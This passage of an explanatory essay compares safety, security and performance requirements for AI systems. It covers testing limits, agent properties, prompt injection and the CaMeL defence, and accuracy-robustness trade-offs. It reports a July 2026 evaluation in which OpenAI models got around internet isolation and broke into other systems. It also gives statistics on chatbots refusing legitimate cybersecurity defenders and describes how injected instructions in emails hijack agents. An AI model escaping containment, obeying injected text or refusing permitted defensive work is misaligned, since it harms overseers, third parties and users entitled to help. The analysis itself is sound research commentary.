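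Differential privacy in training does not protect data that a system receives later. The braking car's network could satisfy the definition even if the car sent its location to the manufacturer every minute.

### Inputs that exhaust a model

Attackers can make a model unavailable by ruining its accuracy or by using up its computing time. Poisoning that ruins accuracy is usually easy to notice in ordinary performance measurements, though perhaps only after an expensive training run.

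The second kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack, requires only the ability to send inputs. They report that researchers have developed such attacks for many tasks involving images and language. The attacks work because the time and energy needed to produce an answer can depend on the input. The braking car's controller, for example, takes longer when more objects are in view. If its list of objects had no maximum length, someone could hold up a poster with 500 small figures that the network mistook for pedestrians. The controller would then need 103 milliseconds instead of at most 13, and the car would miss its braking deadline. With language models, an attacker can request something that leads to a very long answer.

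A few long-running requests can block a service for everyone. The server in the earlier example can hold 150 requests at once and complete 75 ordinary ones a second. If an attacker's requests take 60 seconds each, 2.5 of them per second are enough to occupy all 150 places.

The usual remedy is to limit the resources that each request and each user may consume. If the server stops every request after 5 seconds, the attacker has to send 30 a second to fill it, and a limit per user makes that harder. Engineers often cannot predict which inputs will make a learned model use a lot of resources, but an ordinary program can time the model and stop it, whatever it is doing. "No request runs for more than 5 seconds" is then a safety property that engineers can establish without analysing the network.

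Designers who set a limit must also decide what happens when a request reaches it. The car's controller finishes on time because it accepts at most 50 objects. But if it ignored the 51st, an attacker could use a poster to fill the list with false objects and keep a real pedestrian off it. The controller should keep the nearest objects, or brake whenever the list is full. On a server, the limit also cuts off honest users with long tasks, and an attacker with thousands of accounts can still use up the server's total capacity.

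Robustness certificates do not guarantee availability. A smoothed classifier abstains when the votes are too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force an abstention with a change smaller than the radius within which the true majority stays the same. If a car treats an abstention as a possible obstacle and brakes, the attacker can use this method to stop the car, but not to make it overlook a pedestrian.

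### Misuse as a fourth category

In what NIST calls misuse, an attacker gets around restrictions that a generative model's owner has placed on its use, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people. For example, a person might get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. The model remains available and need not reveal anyone's private data. The attacker may be a paying customer, and the victim may have no connection with the system.

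Misuse could arguably count as a violation of integrity, since the attacker makes the model produce something its owner did not intend. It is a separate category because different people need protection. Altering the car's view of the road endangers the people in and around the car, who want it to work as designed. A user who misuses a chatbot gets what they asked for, and the restriction is there to protect other people.

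Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety. They instead separate safety from security by intention, so a chatbot has a safety problem if it gives harmful medical advice by mistake, but a security problem if it gives the same advice because somebody deliberately bypassed its filters.

However they classify misuse, developers have no guarantee against it comparable to a robustness certificate or differential privacy. Both limit how much a small change can affect the result, without requiring a definition of the right answer. A guarantee against misuse would need a definition of harm, because it would have to rule out harmful answers to any request, including requests unlike those in the developer's tests.

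## Language models and AI agents as hard cases

Developers have no definition of harm that covers every possible request to a chatbot, and for most requests they also have no definition of a correct answer. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis concludes that for large language models "rigorous testing seems almost impossible". His argument has four steps:

1. A rigorous test needs a condition P(x, y) that an oracle can judge true or false of each prompt x and response y.
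2. Nobody can state such a condition for open-ended language, because nobody has characterised how a response should relate to a prompt.
3. Testers can try only a tiny share of all prompts, so they need a measure of how well their selection covers the rest. Natural language seems to offer none.
4. A test result for a language model therefore reflects the opinions of whoever chose the questions and graded the answers, and provides no objective evidence.

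Sifakis points out that prompts and answers consist of separate symbols and have a limited length, so a finite table could in principle list every acceptable pair. Writing that table would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and somebody would have to decide which answers to accept for each meaningful one.

He also rejects high benchmark scores as proof that a model understands language, partly because nobody can show that the benchmarks are free of bias.

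### Technical and non-technical systems

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis restates the problem as a difference between technical and non-technical systems. In a technical system, such as a chess program or an autopilot, a mathematical condition on the inputs and outputs unambiguously defines the correct output. A non-technical system has sensory or linguistic inputs and outputs, which somebody has to interpret. In his view, even judging that "Paris" correctly answers "What is the capital of France?" depends on interpretation. He concedes that people can check such factual answers unambiguously, but holds that a verdict on whether an answer is fair or unbiased has "no objective value".

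The distinction between technical and non-technical works better for claims about systems than for systems themselves. Sifakis's main example of a technical system is the self-driving car, although its cameras supply sensory input. This makes sense only because the claims he wants to test concern speeds, positions and traffic rules. Whether a picture shows a pedestrian is a non-technical question for the braking car's network, but "the gap is never zero while the car is moving" is a technical claim about the car that contains the network. Likewise, "no response is longer than 200 words" is a technical claim about a chatbot.

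Engineers can sometimes turn a non-technical claim into a technical one by restricting the format of the answer. If the correct answer is "Paris", a program that searches for that word would also accept "Certainly not Paris". If the tester asks for only the name of the city, the program can simply compare the answer with "Paris". This restricted test may provide little evidence of how well the model explains French history, but its result doesn't depend on who grades it.

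### Outputs that a program can check

Some of the most valuable outputs of language models already have a restricted format. For example, if a user asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, a tester can run the program on many lists and use a checker to confirm that each result is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. This check doesn't depend on how the program works. As with any software, a program that passes may still fail on another list.

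A mathematical proof written in a formal language allows a stronger check, because a proof checker examines every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since the checker would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

If such a check runs on every output during use, testers don't need a coverage measure for the property it checks. For example, if a system shows users a proof only after a correct checker has accepted it, no user ever sees an invalid proof, even for prompts that nobody has tested. This is a safety property of the model and checker together, much as a guard can protect a car from its network's mistakes. The model may still fail so often that the system is useless, so testers would have to measure its failure rate separately.

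These cases fall under the exception that Sifakis makes for parts of language with a rigorous meaning. The exception doesn't cover medical advice or a summary of an accident report, where no program can decide whether the output is good.

### Measuring whether judges agree

Human judges can grade such a summary, and testers can measure how far the grade depends on the judge. They give the same items to two judges separately and count how often the verdicts match. Since some verdicts match by chance, researchers often report a corrected figure called kappa:

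κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two judges each approve 90% of a chatbot's answers. They would agree on 82% by chance, so if they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only about 0.33.

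*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how to validate AI agents, provides an example. Two raters independently sorted 262 papers by their main concern, such as safety or task performance. They reached a kappa of 0.812, which, given how many papers fell into each category, corresponds to agreement on roughly 86% of them. The sorting required interpretation because many papers had several concerns, but the raters worked from a written codebook, refined in a pilot round, with rules for borderline cases.

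The high kappa is some evidence that not every judgement about language is merely subjective. It suggests that the criteria were clear enough for two people to apply alike, as Sifakis requires of human oracles. Sorting papers is probably easier than grading medical advice, though, so each new task needs its own measurement of agreement. If judges differ on one answer in seven, a one-point difference between two models may depend on who graded them.

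Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. The risk is greater when the judge is another language model, which testers may be tempted to use because it costs less. A judge model trained on much the same text as the model under test may accept the same popular misconception. Testers can compare its verdicts with those of human experts, but if the experts share the misconception, testers will not detect the error from kappa.

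For contested values such as fairness, a tester can instead test a claim about people's opinions, for example that at least 80% of a company's customers consider the answers fair. Sifakis includes the opinion of a population among the things that tests can study. A random survey can test this claim, but it can't establish whether the customers are right.

### Sampling from actual use

Testers can estimate how often a model fails in one particular use without measuring coverage of all language. Suppose a chain of garages has a chatbot that receives 50,000 questions a month. A tester draws 1,000 of them at random, and judges find errors in 50 of the answers. The error rate is then about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.4 percentage points. The calculation requires only that every question had the same chance of selection.

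This procedure nearly meets the requirements of Sifakis's own testing framework. If efficiency depends on the number of questions, adding questions never lowers it. Two random samples of the same size usually give similar scores, but hand-picked samples can give very different ones, so his reproducibility requirement holds only for random samples. Sifakis also wants test cases to reflect their significance, which can mean how likely the environment is to produce them. A random sample from the chatbot's records reflects that likelihood without anyone having to classify the questions.

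The result applies only to the kinds of questions customers asked that month. If the garages start to sell electric cars, customers will also ask about batteries. A developer who has not yet released a chatbot has no records to sample from. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If none of the 1,000 answers contains dangerous advice, the rule of three implies that the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 150 dangerous answers a month. The result also does not cover people who try to provoke dangerous answers, because they do not choose their questions at random.

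Sampling gives objective evidence about how often a system fails in a stated use, as long as the judges' criteria are clear, so "no objective evidence" is too strong. Sifakis's position is easier to defend if he means claims about every possible prompt, which are the claims that security requires.

Sifakis briefly considers replacing rigorous tests with the kind of exam people take to qualify for a profession. His main objection is that small changes to a question can change a language model's answer. A student who correctly calculates the braking distance of a red car can presumably do it for a blue one, so a few exam questions support a broad conclusion about the student. Testers can measure a model's instability by rewording each question and counting the changed answers. This form of metamorphic testing doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a model that always gives the same wrong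 answer would pass.

### Formal properties of agents

An AI agent acts through tools, such as programs that send emails or make payments. Each tool call has a fixed format, so engineers can state precise conditions on the calls even when the request behind them is vague. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which a "host agent" receives a request, divides it into steps, and passes the steps to other agents or tools.

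In their example, a user asks a financial planner to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third makes the investment. A liveness property requires that every request eventually gets a response:

AG(request → AF response)

AG means "in every state of every possible run", and AF means "at some point, however the run continues". A safety property requires that the host agent never starts a step before the steps it depends on are complete:

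AG(start(i) → completed(p))

for every step i and every step p on which it depends. The planner therefore cannot invest the money before the risk calculation is complete.

A program can check the safety property on a record of the agent's steps without interpreting any language. Neither property depends on the quality of the work, so the planner can satisfy both even if it calculates the wrong risk, makes a bad investment and replies with gibberish.

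Another property requires a validation module to approve a tool or another agent before the host agent can call it. Allegrini and colleagues assume that this module works correctly. Part of its job is to assess how other agents behave, so they are assuming that much of the difficulty of testing language models has already been overcome.

Writing the requirements in logic makes it easier to find conflicts between them before building the planner. One of the paper's other properties requires a step that ends in a permanent error to stay in that state, and another requires the host agent to respond only after it has started every step. If the risk calculation ends in a permanent error, the investment step can never start, so the host agent may never respond, even to tell the user what went wrong. But the liveness property requires a response. The requirements can all hold only if such a step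 never fails permanently, or if the host agent can replace the plan with a new one.

Allegrini and colleagues do not check any of the properties on a real system. They base their models on the specifications and reference software of two protocols for connecting agents and tools, and leave automatically deriving models from an agent's code to future work. The paper therefore shows what engineers could require of an agent, but gives no evidence that any existing agent meets those requirements.

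### Prompt injection and CaMeL

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system is supposed to treat only as information, and the system follows them. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and information in the same form. Checking the format of retrieved text therefore cannot show that it is safe to read, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*.

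Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a defence called CaMeL that does not rely on a model recognising the attack. Suppose a garage manager tells an agent to book the repair that a customer requested in her latest email. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

- One language model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, find the requested date, and book the repair.
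- Another model reads the email and extracts the date. It has no access to tools.
- An ordinary program carries out the steps, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against security policies.

The sentence "Send me your customer list" in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw it. The email can still supply false data, such as a wrong date. The policies limit the damage, for example by forbidding the agent from sending confidential files to an address that came from an email.

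The central guarantee resembles noninterference, applied to integrity. If two runs have the same request from the manager and the same random choices in the model that writes the program, the program must be the same in both, even if the emails differ. Engineers can establish this from how the parts are connected, without defining what a malicious email looks like, which nobody knows how to do for all emails.

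On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests how well agents complete everyday tasks and resist attacks, an agent with the CaMeL defence completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL doesn't suit some requests, because the right steps depend on text that the planning model is not allowed to see. An extreme example is "Do whatever the customer asks in her email."

CaMeL does not prevent attacks that only change what the user reads. If the manager asks for a summary of the email, hidden instructions can still make the summary false. An attacker may also learn secrets through side channels, such as the number of times the agent fetches a web page. Somebody has to write the policies, and if the policies require the user's approval too often, the user may start to approve everything. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect against a malicious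 user.

### Eight assumptions behind standard tests

CaMeL secures one property of an agent's design, but buyers also want to know how well the whole agent will behave. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 established testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the American and British militaries and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the tested system that these practices rely on. They argue that all eight hold less well for agents.

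| Standard tests assume that | With an agent |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each. | Similar requests can lead to very different sequences of actions. |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance. | The agent chooses what to look up while it works. |
| The connected tools and services stay the same. | The agent may gain tools or helper agents after testing. |
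| Repeated tests are independent samples of a stable process. | Each step affects the next, and memories can carry over between runs. |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system. | Accumulated memories can change behaviour while the software stays the same. |
| The objective is fixed. | The agent sets its own subgoals and may drift from the original aim. |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. | Agents pass generated text to one another, and their separately valid plans may conflict. |
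| A human supervisor can understand the system and step in. | The agent may act too fast, or on too many tasks, for anyone to follow. |

One of their military scenarios shows the trouble with sorting behaviour into classes. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and examine only the harmless one.

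These problems are partly familiar, since ordinary software also gets updates and human supervisors also lose track of simple automation. Engineers can restore some of the assumptions by erasing an agent's memory after each task or keeping its list of tools fixed, but this removes abilities that people wanted the agent for. For example, an agent cannot keep track of a developing situation for several days if its memory is erased every morning.

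Richard and colleagues derived most of their conclusions from descriptions of tests and agents, and ran no experiments to see how badly the tests fail. They also had no access to classified practice, which may already deal with some of the gaps. Their list is most useful for finding weak points in a safety case. For example, an engineer who relies on last month's test results should be able to explain why the memories the agent has added since then make no difference.

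They conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about an agent's behaviour, but that narrower claims may become possible as methods mature. Such a claim might cover a limited set of tasks, with a program enforcing rules on the agent's actions and a measured amount of variation between runs. They also want test evidence to expire, and need renewal, once the agent's memory, tools or surroundings have changed enough.

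### What researchers have tested so far

Few studies of AI agents focus on when evidence expires. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records and a few papers from other searches, and kept 262 published between 2019 and March 2026. They classed 105 as mainly about behaviour, such as whether an agent completes its tasks competently and consistently, and 61 as mainly about safety, in which they include resistance to attacks. Only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. The other 82 dealt with regulation or interactions between several agents.

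The kinds of agent studied may help explain the gap. In 209 of the 262 papers, the agent did not adapt, and only 40 involved memory that lasted beyond a session. Two thirds used simulated environments, and about a fifth used real ones. Researchers have therefore mostly studied agents whose test results should go out of date relatively slowly.

Mirto and colleagues counted papers without assessing their quality, and one good study of ageing evidence could be more useful than ten weak benchmarks. A single reviewer decided which papers to include. Each paper has only one main category, so some of the 105 papers on behaviour may also discuss changes over time. Four fifths of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the proportions could soon change.

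The survey does not recommend abandoning older methods, which engineers can still use to test an agent's ordinary components separately, check the format of its tool calls, and test how it handles faulty tool responses. But according to Mirto and colleagues, these methods provide no way to combine such results into a claim about the whole sequence of actions.

Many benchmarks grade only the end of that sequence. Mirto and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that makes a plausible recommendation based on out-of-date laboratory results. A doctor who sees only the recommendation may approve it. A program can check part of the problem exactly by comparing the time of the recommendation with the date of the results the agent retrieved. "The agent never recommends a treatment based on blood tests more than two days old" is a safety property, and one record of the agent's actions is enough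 to show a violation, even if the patient recovers.

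## Overlaps and conflicts between the three types

A medical agent might recommend a treatment based on old blood tests because its software has a bug, or because somebody forged the dates in the hospital's records. The recommendation is equally bad, but most people would call the first a safety failure and the second a security failure. With language models and AI agents, the distinction is often less clear, and people draw it in at least three ways.

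### Intent, access and direction of harm

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, so that safety concerns accidents and security concerns attacks. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis distinguishes them by access, so that security properties guarantee that only authorised users can get into a system, while safety properties rule out dangerous states, including those that authorised users cause. Engineers may also distinguish them by the direction of harm, so that safety concerns harm the system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm done to the system from outside.

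The three criteria agree on simple cases. If a car hits a wall because its brakes have worn out, that is a safety failure by all three. If a thief breaks into the manufacturer's computers and copies the braking software, that is a security failure.

They agree less often on the four cases in the table. The last case happened in July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. The company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the models' actions were unintended and resulted from their attempts to solve the evaluation's tasks.

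| Case | Intent | Access | Direction of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised user coaxes harmful instructions out of a chatbot. | Security | Safety | Safety |
| A model repeats private training data to a user who did not ask for them. | Safety | Security | Safety |
| An attacker poisons the training data. | Security | Depends on the attacker's route | Security |
| An AI agent under test breaks into another company's systems. | Safety for the developer, unclear for the other company | Safety for the developer, security for the other company | Safety for the developer, security for the other company |

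The chatbot case shows a weakness of using intent as a criterion. Two people might ask a chatbot the same question about mixing cleaning products, one to avoid poisonous fumes and the other to make them. If the chatbot gives both a recipe, the intent criterion puts their conversations in different categories, although the records are identical and the developer has to fix the same fault.

Access is easier to check, because a company can compare a login with its list of accounts. But the criterion leaves out malicious insiders, whom Lin and colleagues reasonably count among the attackers that security has to deal with. A hospital employee who uses their own login to sell patient records, for example, is an authorised user. With a public chatbot, anyone who opens an account is authorised, so hardly any attempt to get around its restrictions would count as a security issue. Sifakis accepts this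 consequence and classes a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb as a safety violation.

Sifakis's earlier definitions lead to a different answer. *Testing System Intelligence* defines security as resilience to attacks on data integrity, privacy and availability, whoever the attacker is. Coaxing bomb instructions out of a model is then a security failure, if making the model break its owner's rules counts as damaging its integrity. It could hardly be a safety failure, because the paper requires an explicit condition on the system's variables to define a bad state, and nobody has one for harmful instructions. The same conversation would therefore have been a security failure, or neither kind, under the 2023 definitions, but is a safety failure under those of 2026.

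Whether the training data leak is a security failure depends on what the user has access to. Sifakis treats a privacy breach as a security failure because access control has failed. But his definition is about access to the agent, and this user was allowed to use the agent but not to see the data.

Poisoning raises a similar problem. An attacker who breaks into the developer's storage to alter the training data gains unauthorised access, but one who publishes a false web page and waits for the developer to collect it does not. In the second case, the resulting model resembles a product with a manufacturing flaw, which Sifakis puts under safety. If failures are classified by the direction of harm, poisoning starts as a security failure, but if the poisoned network later overlooks a pedestrian, the system is then harming the world.

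The type of failure in the July incident depends on which company's system is considered. OpenAI's system did harm that nobody had intended, which is a safety failure. Hugging Face's system let in an intruder, which is a security failure, at least by the criteria of access and direction of harm. The intent criterion is less clear, because Lin and colleagues have in mind attackers who are people or organisations, and no person had decided to attack Hugging Face. Its defences still had to withstand the same actions as if someone had.

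The labels work better for requirements than for incidents, and one requirement can be both a safety and a security property. "The chatbot never explains how to make a bomb" forbids a bad output, like a safety property, and developers want it to hold even against users who try to get around it, like a security property. An engineer learns more by asking what must never happen and who might try to make it happen than by choosing a label. For the braking car, "never hits a stationary obstacle" is a different claim when an attacker can send radio messages than when nobody interferes.

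### What institutions do with the label

The label can determine which experts an institution hires and which problems it leaves to others. On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the government, says the new name reflects a focus on matters such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

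Officials also played down the change. The minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. Critics disagreed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, saw a pivot from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) noted the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

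The old name already covered criminal use of AI, since the government had interpreted AI safety as preventing harm "whether accidental or deliberate", as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British Parliament. Accidents also remained part of the institute's role under the new name. Ten days after the announcement, a ministerial statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025) described the institute as critical to dealing with risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The decision to leave out bias is probably a better guide to the institute's work than the new name.

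AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners disagreed about the July 2026 incident. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Booth (2026) writes in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* that the two groups also clash over who gets to decide whether AI is safe.

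Each diagnosis implies a different remedy. Alignment researchers want to change the model, whereas security practitioners want to limit what any model can reach. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly prefer guards to trust in a learned component. An expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) takes the incidents as proof that even leading companies cannot guarantee alignment in every situation. That is also a good reason to limit what models can reach, because isolation matters most when nobody can be sure how a model will behave.

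The essay on loss of control takes a middle position, arguing that known methods of control would have prevented the July incident but that controlling more capable agents will need new research. A companion essay, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, objects to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as an "AI safety" problem for alignment to solve. It argues that AI amplifies an existing risk and criticises governments for long underinvesting in pandemic preparation. A government that accepts the "AI safety" label might spend its money on training methods and neglect defences that would also help against an ordinary epidemic.

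### Fire doors and security patches

Requirements of different types can conflict even when everyone agrees on how to label them. A building's fire rules require a door to open for anyone trying to get out, while its security rules require the same door to stay shut against intruders. If the door has a single lock that is either locked or unlocked, neither setting satisfies both rules when there is a fire inside and a burglar outside.

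The usual solution is a bar on the inside that opens the door without a key, while the outside stays locked. The two rules are compatible, because one concerns people going out and the other concerns people coming in. The conflict came from using a lock that blocked both. Some of it remains, since a person inside can still open the door for an accomplice. If the lock instead releases whenever the fire alarm sounds, a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm. Lin and colleagues make the related point that a building's fire protection itself needs protection against tampering.

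Software updates create a conflict that is harder to avoid through design. Suppose someone publishes the nine-digit number that crashes the braking car's controller. A programmer might correct the mistake in a day, but the safety evidence covers only the old version. If approving the new one takes six months, every car of that model stays open to attack until then. If the manufacturer installs the correction at once, the cars run software that nobody has properly tested.

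Engineers can reduce this conflict by separating the parts that need frequent updates from those that need long testing. If a separate program handles the radio, and engineers have proved that it cannot influence the brakes, the evidence about braking remains valid when the radio program is updated. Until a fix is ready, the manufacturer can also switch off the radio, giving up some availability to keep the brakes safe.

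Developers of language models face a similar choice when somebody finds a way around a restriction. Retraining the model can change its answers to unrelated questions, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Adding a separate filter leaves the model unchanged but may block honest users. Lin and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each correction creates a new weakness for attackers to exploit.

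Security measures also take time. The braking car had 17 milliseconds left for its brakes to respond. If the engineers encrypt the pictures the camera sends to the computer, and this takes 20 milliseconds, the car misses its deadline and may hit the obstacle. A faster chip would remove the conflict but cost more.

### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

A better lock was enough to resolve the conflict over the fire door, but with learned models it is harder to tell whether a conflict comes from the requirements or from current methods. Researchers have argued about this most over robustness to small, deliberate changes in a picture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

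Their example uses artificial data with two equally common classes, which we can call "pedestrian" (+1) and "clear" (−1). Each data point has one strong cue, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has many weak cues, say 10,000, each a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.03 for a pedestrian and −0.03 for a clear road.

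A single weak cue is nearly useless, since its sign is right only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 cues has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every cue by up to 0.06. This is far too little to turn the strong cue from +1 into −1. But it moves the centre of each weak cue from +0.03 to −0.03, or the other way round, so the average of the weak cues has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

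No classifier can get much more than 95% on ordinary examples without losing robustness. Let p be the reliability of the strong cue and δ the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples. Tsipras and colleagues proved that

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

When p is 95%, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary examples is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. If it is right on only 96% of ordinary examples, the limit rises to 76%.

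The 19% comes from how the classifier handles conflicts between the strong cue and the weak cues. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong cue is wrong and the weak cues, taken together, are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak cues in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attack reverses the weak cues, which then conflict with the strong cue in 95% of examples. The classifier can't tell these conflicts from the earlier ones, so it still follows the weak cues at least four fifths of the time, but now they are wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all examples. In the other 5%, the strong and weak cues all point to the wrong answer.

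More training examples would not remove the limit, because it comes from the nature of the data rather than the number of examples. Experiments with real pictures fitted the theory. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on few pictures, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits, but it reduced accuracy when they used the full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for classifying photographs and found that the more accurate ones were less robust.

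However, real pictures may not resemble the artificial data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four collections of images. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attackers in experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031.

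They then proved that such a gap makes a perfect classifier possible. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each picture the label of the nearest class. An attacker who moves a pedestrian picture by less than r leaves it less than r from the pedestrian class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual attack.

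The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite sample can have wide gaps even when the trade-off is unavoidable. In the artificial data above, two examples with 10,000 random cues each are virtually certain to differ by more than 3 in at least one cue, which is 50 times the attacker's 0.06. By this measure, the data would look very well separated, although no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the collected pictures, not the wider set of pictures they represent. They also had to set aside a few examples, such as identical pictures with different labels.

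Road images with and without pedestrians are probably less clearly separated than the categories in a collection of tidy photographs. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van first appears as a few pixels of sleeve, in an image almost identical to one of an empty road. However, people recognise most pedestrians despite invisible changes to a picture, which suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness need not be severe for this task.

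Nobody has shown that engineers must choose between accuracy and robustness on real pictures, but current methods for making networks robust still lower their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, for example, got 67% of their ImageNet pictures right at a low noise level, but only 44% with four times as much noise. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks did much better on their training pictures than on new ones, and that dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap.

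The loss in accuracy may also be uneven. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes research in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy between classes. A pedestrian detector could lose little accuracy on average and still become much worse at detecting children, so engineers should measure the loss separately for each group that matters.

### The price of privacy

Differential privacy adds noise, which makes results less precise. Suppose 1,000 cars take part in the earlier survey about cancer clinics, with ε = 1, and 10% of their drivers have visited one. Truthful answers would give a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The noisy answers raise it to 6.2 points, and the carmaker would need 11 times as many cars to bring it back down to 1.9. With the stricter ε = 0.1, the margin is 62 points, which makes the survey useless.

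The trade-off between privacy and performance follows from the mathematics of differential privacy, but its size depends on the method and the amount of data. Google measured it with VaultGemma, a language model it released in 2025 and trained with differential privacy at ε = 2. Google reports that the model performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to single passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is far weaker for a document that fills ten passages.

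Protection against prompt injection has a cost too, which for the CaMeL defence was seven percentage points of an agent's success rate.

### Refusing the wrong people

A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, much as a car set to brake cautiously will brake for obstacles that are not there. This is especially a problem in cybersecurity, where defenders study the same weaknesses as attackers and use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* measured the problem with 2,390 real requests from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers.

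All these requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that 12.2% of the conversations ended in an outright refusal. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software, but zero for reading a system's logs, a task that involves little threatening vocabulary. Requests with words such as "exploit" were refused 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Users who said they had permission were refused more often.

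These figures measure only one side of the trade-off because the data contain no attackers. A model that refused nobody would have a perfect score. To decide how strict a model should be, a developer needs both of its error rates, as with missed obstacles and false alarms. These rates may differ between models.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that strict limits mostly hurt defenders. Attackers can use models that anyone may download and modify, which he estimates are only a few months behind the best restricted ones. They also avoid services where a company might notice and block them. He therefore wants companies to offer strong cybersecurity abilities widely and watch for abuse. His argument is weaker for an ability that only the newest models have, because a few months may be enough time for a serious attack before defenders fix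 their software.

Companies could also set restrictions based on who a user is instead of guessing intent from the user's words. A provider might confirm once that somebody works for a hospital's security team and then loosen the restrictions on their account. Defenders would get fewer refusals, but so would anyone who stole such an account, and a student team without an employer to vouch for it might still not get help.

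## Requirements that the three types leave out

A system could satisfy every safety, security and performance requirement, in the sense of Sifakis's 2023 list, and still be useless. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request gives no dangerous instructions, reveals no private data, and answers quickly with little computation. The car that never moves could also meet all three types of requirement, as long as its network processes ten pictures a second.

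### Doing the job at all

A requirement such as "the car takes its passengers to the address they enter" is hard to place in the list. With a deadline, it is formally a safety property, as explained earlier. But if late arrivals count as safety failures, we can no longer use the word "safety" to distinguish the requirements that protect people from harm. Without a deadline, it is a liveness property, and the list has no heading for those. Performance doesn't fit either if it concerns resources.

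The gap is odd, because the same paper is largely about whether machines can do people's jobs. Sifakis proposes a *replacement test*, in which a system S₁ can replace a system S₂ at a task if it succeeds in every case where S₂ does:

P(t, C[S₂](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S₁](t)) for every test case t

Here P is the success criterion for the task and C is the context in which both systems work. A system can fail this strict test even if it makes fewer errors than the human it would replace. Suppose a human driver completes 990 of 1,000 delivery routes and a driverless van completes 999. If the human completes the one route on which the van fails, the van cannot replace the human.

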